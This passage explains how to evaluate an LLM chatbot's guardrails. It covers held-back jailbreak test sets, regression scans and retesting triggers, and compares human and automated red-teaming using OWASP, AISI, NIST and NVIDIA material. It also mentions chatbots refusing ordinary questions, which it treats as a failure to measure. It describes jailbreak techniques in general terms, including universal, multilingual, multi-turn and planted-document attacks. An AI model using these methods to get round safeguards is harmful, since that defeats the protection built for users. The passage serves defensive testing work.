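If the dealer fixes every hit and then reruns the same probes, the scan will eventually find nothing, even if the chatbot is not much safer. A guardrail that blocked only the scanner's exact prompts would produce the same result. When Derczynski and colleagues introduced garak, they warned that defenders work to score highly on known vulnerabilities without concern for how well their defences generalise.

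Testing the guardrail on held-back attacks reveals this kind of overfitting. Suppose the dealer has collected 40 confirmed attacks that got past the old guardrail, uses 20 to improve it and holds back the other 20. The new version catches 19 of the 20 it was tuned on but only 11 of the held-back ones. If it were equally good at both, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Catching those 11 is still progress, because the old guardrail missed all of them. But the 55% catch rate on held-back attacks is a much better guide to how the new version will do on similar attacks than the 95% rate on the attacks it was tuned on.

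The prompts have to be split into training and test halves by technique, with all variations of a jailbreak in the same half. If the scanner produced ten variations of one jailbreak and five went into each half, the guardrail could learn the jailbreak from the first five and recognise the others, much as PIGuard seems to have done in Liu's study.

A held-back attack is also useful for only a few decisions, because once the dealer changes the guardrail in response to the result, the attack has become part of the tuning. The dealer can then move it to the offline set and replace it with a new one, perhaps from an attacking LLM or an employee who hasn't seen the earlier hits.

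Attacks used for tuning are still useful as tests, because a later change may let them through again. Before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it ran regression tests on jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. It also ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest attacking systems.

### Cost and frequency

An offline test is usually quicker than a scan, which needs a full reply to every attempt. At 0.2 seconds per message, a guardrail can classify 2,000 stored messages in about seven minutes. If a scanner sends attempts one at a time and each reply takes three seconds, a large garak probe with 1,280 attempts takes about an hour, and 20 such probes take most of a day.

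Staff time may well cost more than computing. The scan that Erez and colleagues studied cost about $15. An employee who spent a minute checking each of 64 hits, and a minute on each of 100 replies that the detector passed, would need nearly three hours and would still have to investigate the real failures.

It makes sense to run the offline test after every change to a guardrail, a short scan before every release, and the full scan only for larger changes. OWASP recommends rerunning security tests regularly, and at least before deployment, and reviewing the choice of attacks and detectors each time.

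Some events should prompt a new test straight away. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government body now called the AI Security Institute, gives several examples for powerful models. One is a developer's decision to let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). Others are the release of new software for building agents and the discovery of new ways around safeguards. For the dealer, the triggers might look like this:

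| Event | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| A guardrail gets a new version, threshold or instructions | The offline test of that guardrail, then a short scan and the harmless messages through the application |
| The chatbot gets a new model or system prompt | The scans of the bare model and the application, the harmless messages, and the output guardrail's offline test with new replies |
| The chatbot gets a new tool, document source or language | Offline tests with new examples, then a scan that uses the new route |
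| Someone publishes a new kind of attack | A scan with that attack |
| Customers complain that the chatbot refuses ordinary questions | The harmless messages, with the complaints added |

The dealer needs a regular date as well, because suppliers can update a model or a guardrail without the dealer noticing.

### What institutions recommend and developers do

NVIDIA supplies tools for both vulnerability scans and offline guardrail tests. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.cli.evaluate* documents separate offline commands for guardrails that moderate content, keep the conversation on topic, check facts or detect invented claims. The moderation command can test the input and output checks separately. By default, it uses only 50 prompts, all of them harmful. Even if a guardrail caught all 50, its true miss rate could still be about 6%, and measuring false alarms would require a further run on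 harmless prompts.

A newer NVIDIA tool combines features of the two tests. It sends stored examples with known correct outcomes through the whole application, so it can test the assembled chatbot on the same messages every time. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes a trial on the ABC bot, the handbook chatbot from the earlier scans, now with Llama 3.1 70B as its model. NVIDIA wrote 215 test interactions, about 10% of them with several turns. An LLM judged whether each reply matched the expected behaviour. NVIDIA recommends running such a judge several times and having people label the cases on which its verdicts vary, as well as a sample for each policy. These were the results:

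| Configuration | Policy violations detected | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 75.0% | 0.91 seconds |
| Content moderation | 83.0% | 1.29 seconds |
| Jailbreak detection added | 89.1% | 1.36 seconds |
| Topic control added | 98.9% | 1.44 seconds |

The 75% measured without guardrails presumably consists of requests that the model itself refused, helped by its instructions. The guardrails then handled about 96% of the remainder and added roughly half a second to each reply. As with Unit 42's filters, each guardrail is credited only with requests that the earlier ones missed, so the table does not show which is best. NVIDIA gives no false positive rate.

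The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (OWASP, 2025) also covers both kinds of test. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The guide tells testers to check whether a weakness in the model can be reproduced in the real system. For content filters, it suggests that handwritten test cases may be more efficient than trying to get harmful replies out of the model, which is the argument for an offline test. It also tells testers to review automated results manually and to test again after repairs. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a newer manual with eight phases.

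AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out five steps for companies that develop the most powerful models. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The evidence can include attacks on all the safeguards together or on single components, and tests on existing datasets. AISI also wants outside parties to gather some of the evidence or to assess it.

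Testing all the safeguards at once is often impractical, so AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published that May, describes testing components separately and then combining the results into one estimate of how much the safeguards slow down someone who wants to misuse the model. A further calculation uses this figure to estimate the risk of deployment. The dealer could borrow the idea by timing how long a tester needs to extract an invented customer's phone number. Any such combined estimate has to allow for safeguards that fail on the same attacks.

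*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the US agency NIST, covers similar topics and has appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes separate layers of protection, which include the model's trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and work to detect and disrupt threats. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits the gain to new training techniques, so the 91.5% measures the model's own refusals, not the classifiers' recall or the protection rate of the whole system. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many different requests) and had then improved the safeguards' coverage of them. It used the attack results much as the dealer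 does in its cycle.

*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's tests of its own models, Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and unnecessarily refused ordinary users less often. The difficult test requests included some from real use and some from human testers.

### Would a human tester find more?

A dealer with a small budget might do better to hire a skilled tester for a few days than to build this cycle, because people can notice failures for which nobody has written a probe. OWASP's guide describes a test of a car manufacturer's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about legal alcohol limits for drivers, the chatbot answered with the laws of English-speaking countries, which was wrong for its users. Nothing in that reply should trigger a content guardrail, and a scanner that searches for harmful content would probably have passed it.

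Human testers also did better in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which studied languages with little training text. In multi-turn conversations, they got harmful replies 75.8% of the time, compared with 59.8% for automatically translated prompts. In Afrikaans the rates were 89.4% and 69.4%, but in Kiswahili, which had only one human tester, the difference was not significant. The human testers were native speakers, so part of their advantage may come from better translation. The success rates also don't measure how many hours each method took.

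*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of automated and manual attacks, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 hacking puzzles that involved LLMs. Counting each person's work on each puzzle as one case, people who used some automation succeeded in 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. However, on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, successful manual attempts were about five times faster.

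The people in this study chose their own methods, so the difference may partly reflect skill or persistence. Mulla and colleagues also labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so the manual group includes many people who soon gave up. The puzzles confirmed each success, which helps a program that tries thousands of variations, but an attacker who wants the dealer's chatbot to say something embarrassing gets no such confirmation.

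Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated execution, but their figures give this only limited support. People who mixed the two methods on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for those who used only automation. This may be because many who mixed methods turned to automation after failing by hand, on puzzles they already found difficult.

Success rates for human testers and automated attacks are hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human testers vary greatly in skill and that an automated attack may make orders of magnitude more attempts in less time.

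Human testers and automated methods each seem to find attacks that the other misses. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often fail to find the unnatural-looking inputs that algorithms discover with access to a model's internals. Automated methods don't naturally arrive at some strategies that people invented, such as certain attacks over several turns, which often work on many models. In *Red teaming for gen AI harms*, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, accepts both purely human testing and human testing with automated tools.

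AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes automated assessments of a model's abilities as broad but shallow. AISI uses their results to guide experts, who then examine the model in depth. Derczynski and colleagues likewise designed garak to be part of a human assessment. The dealer could sensibly follow the same order, running the scan first and then paying an expert to spend two days on whatever the scan can't reach, such as planted documents, long conversations and the email tool.

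None of these studies compares teams that used both a scan and an offline test with teams that used only one, so the case for combining them rests on reasoning and individual examples. In a controlled comparison, researchers would give several teams the same chatbot with the same planted faults and the same number of hours. Some teams would use both tests and others only one, and the researchers would count the faults each team found and the false alarms it raised.
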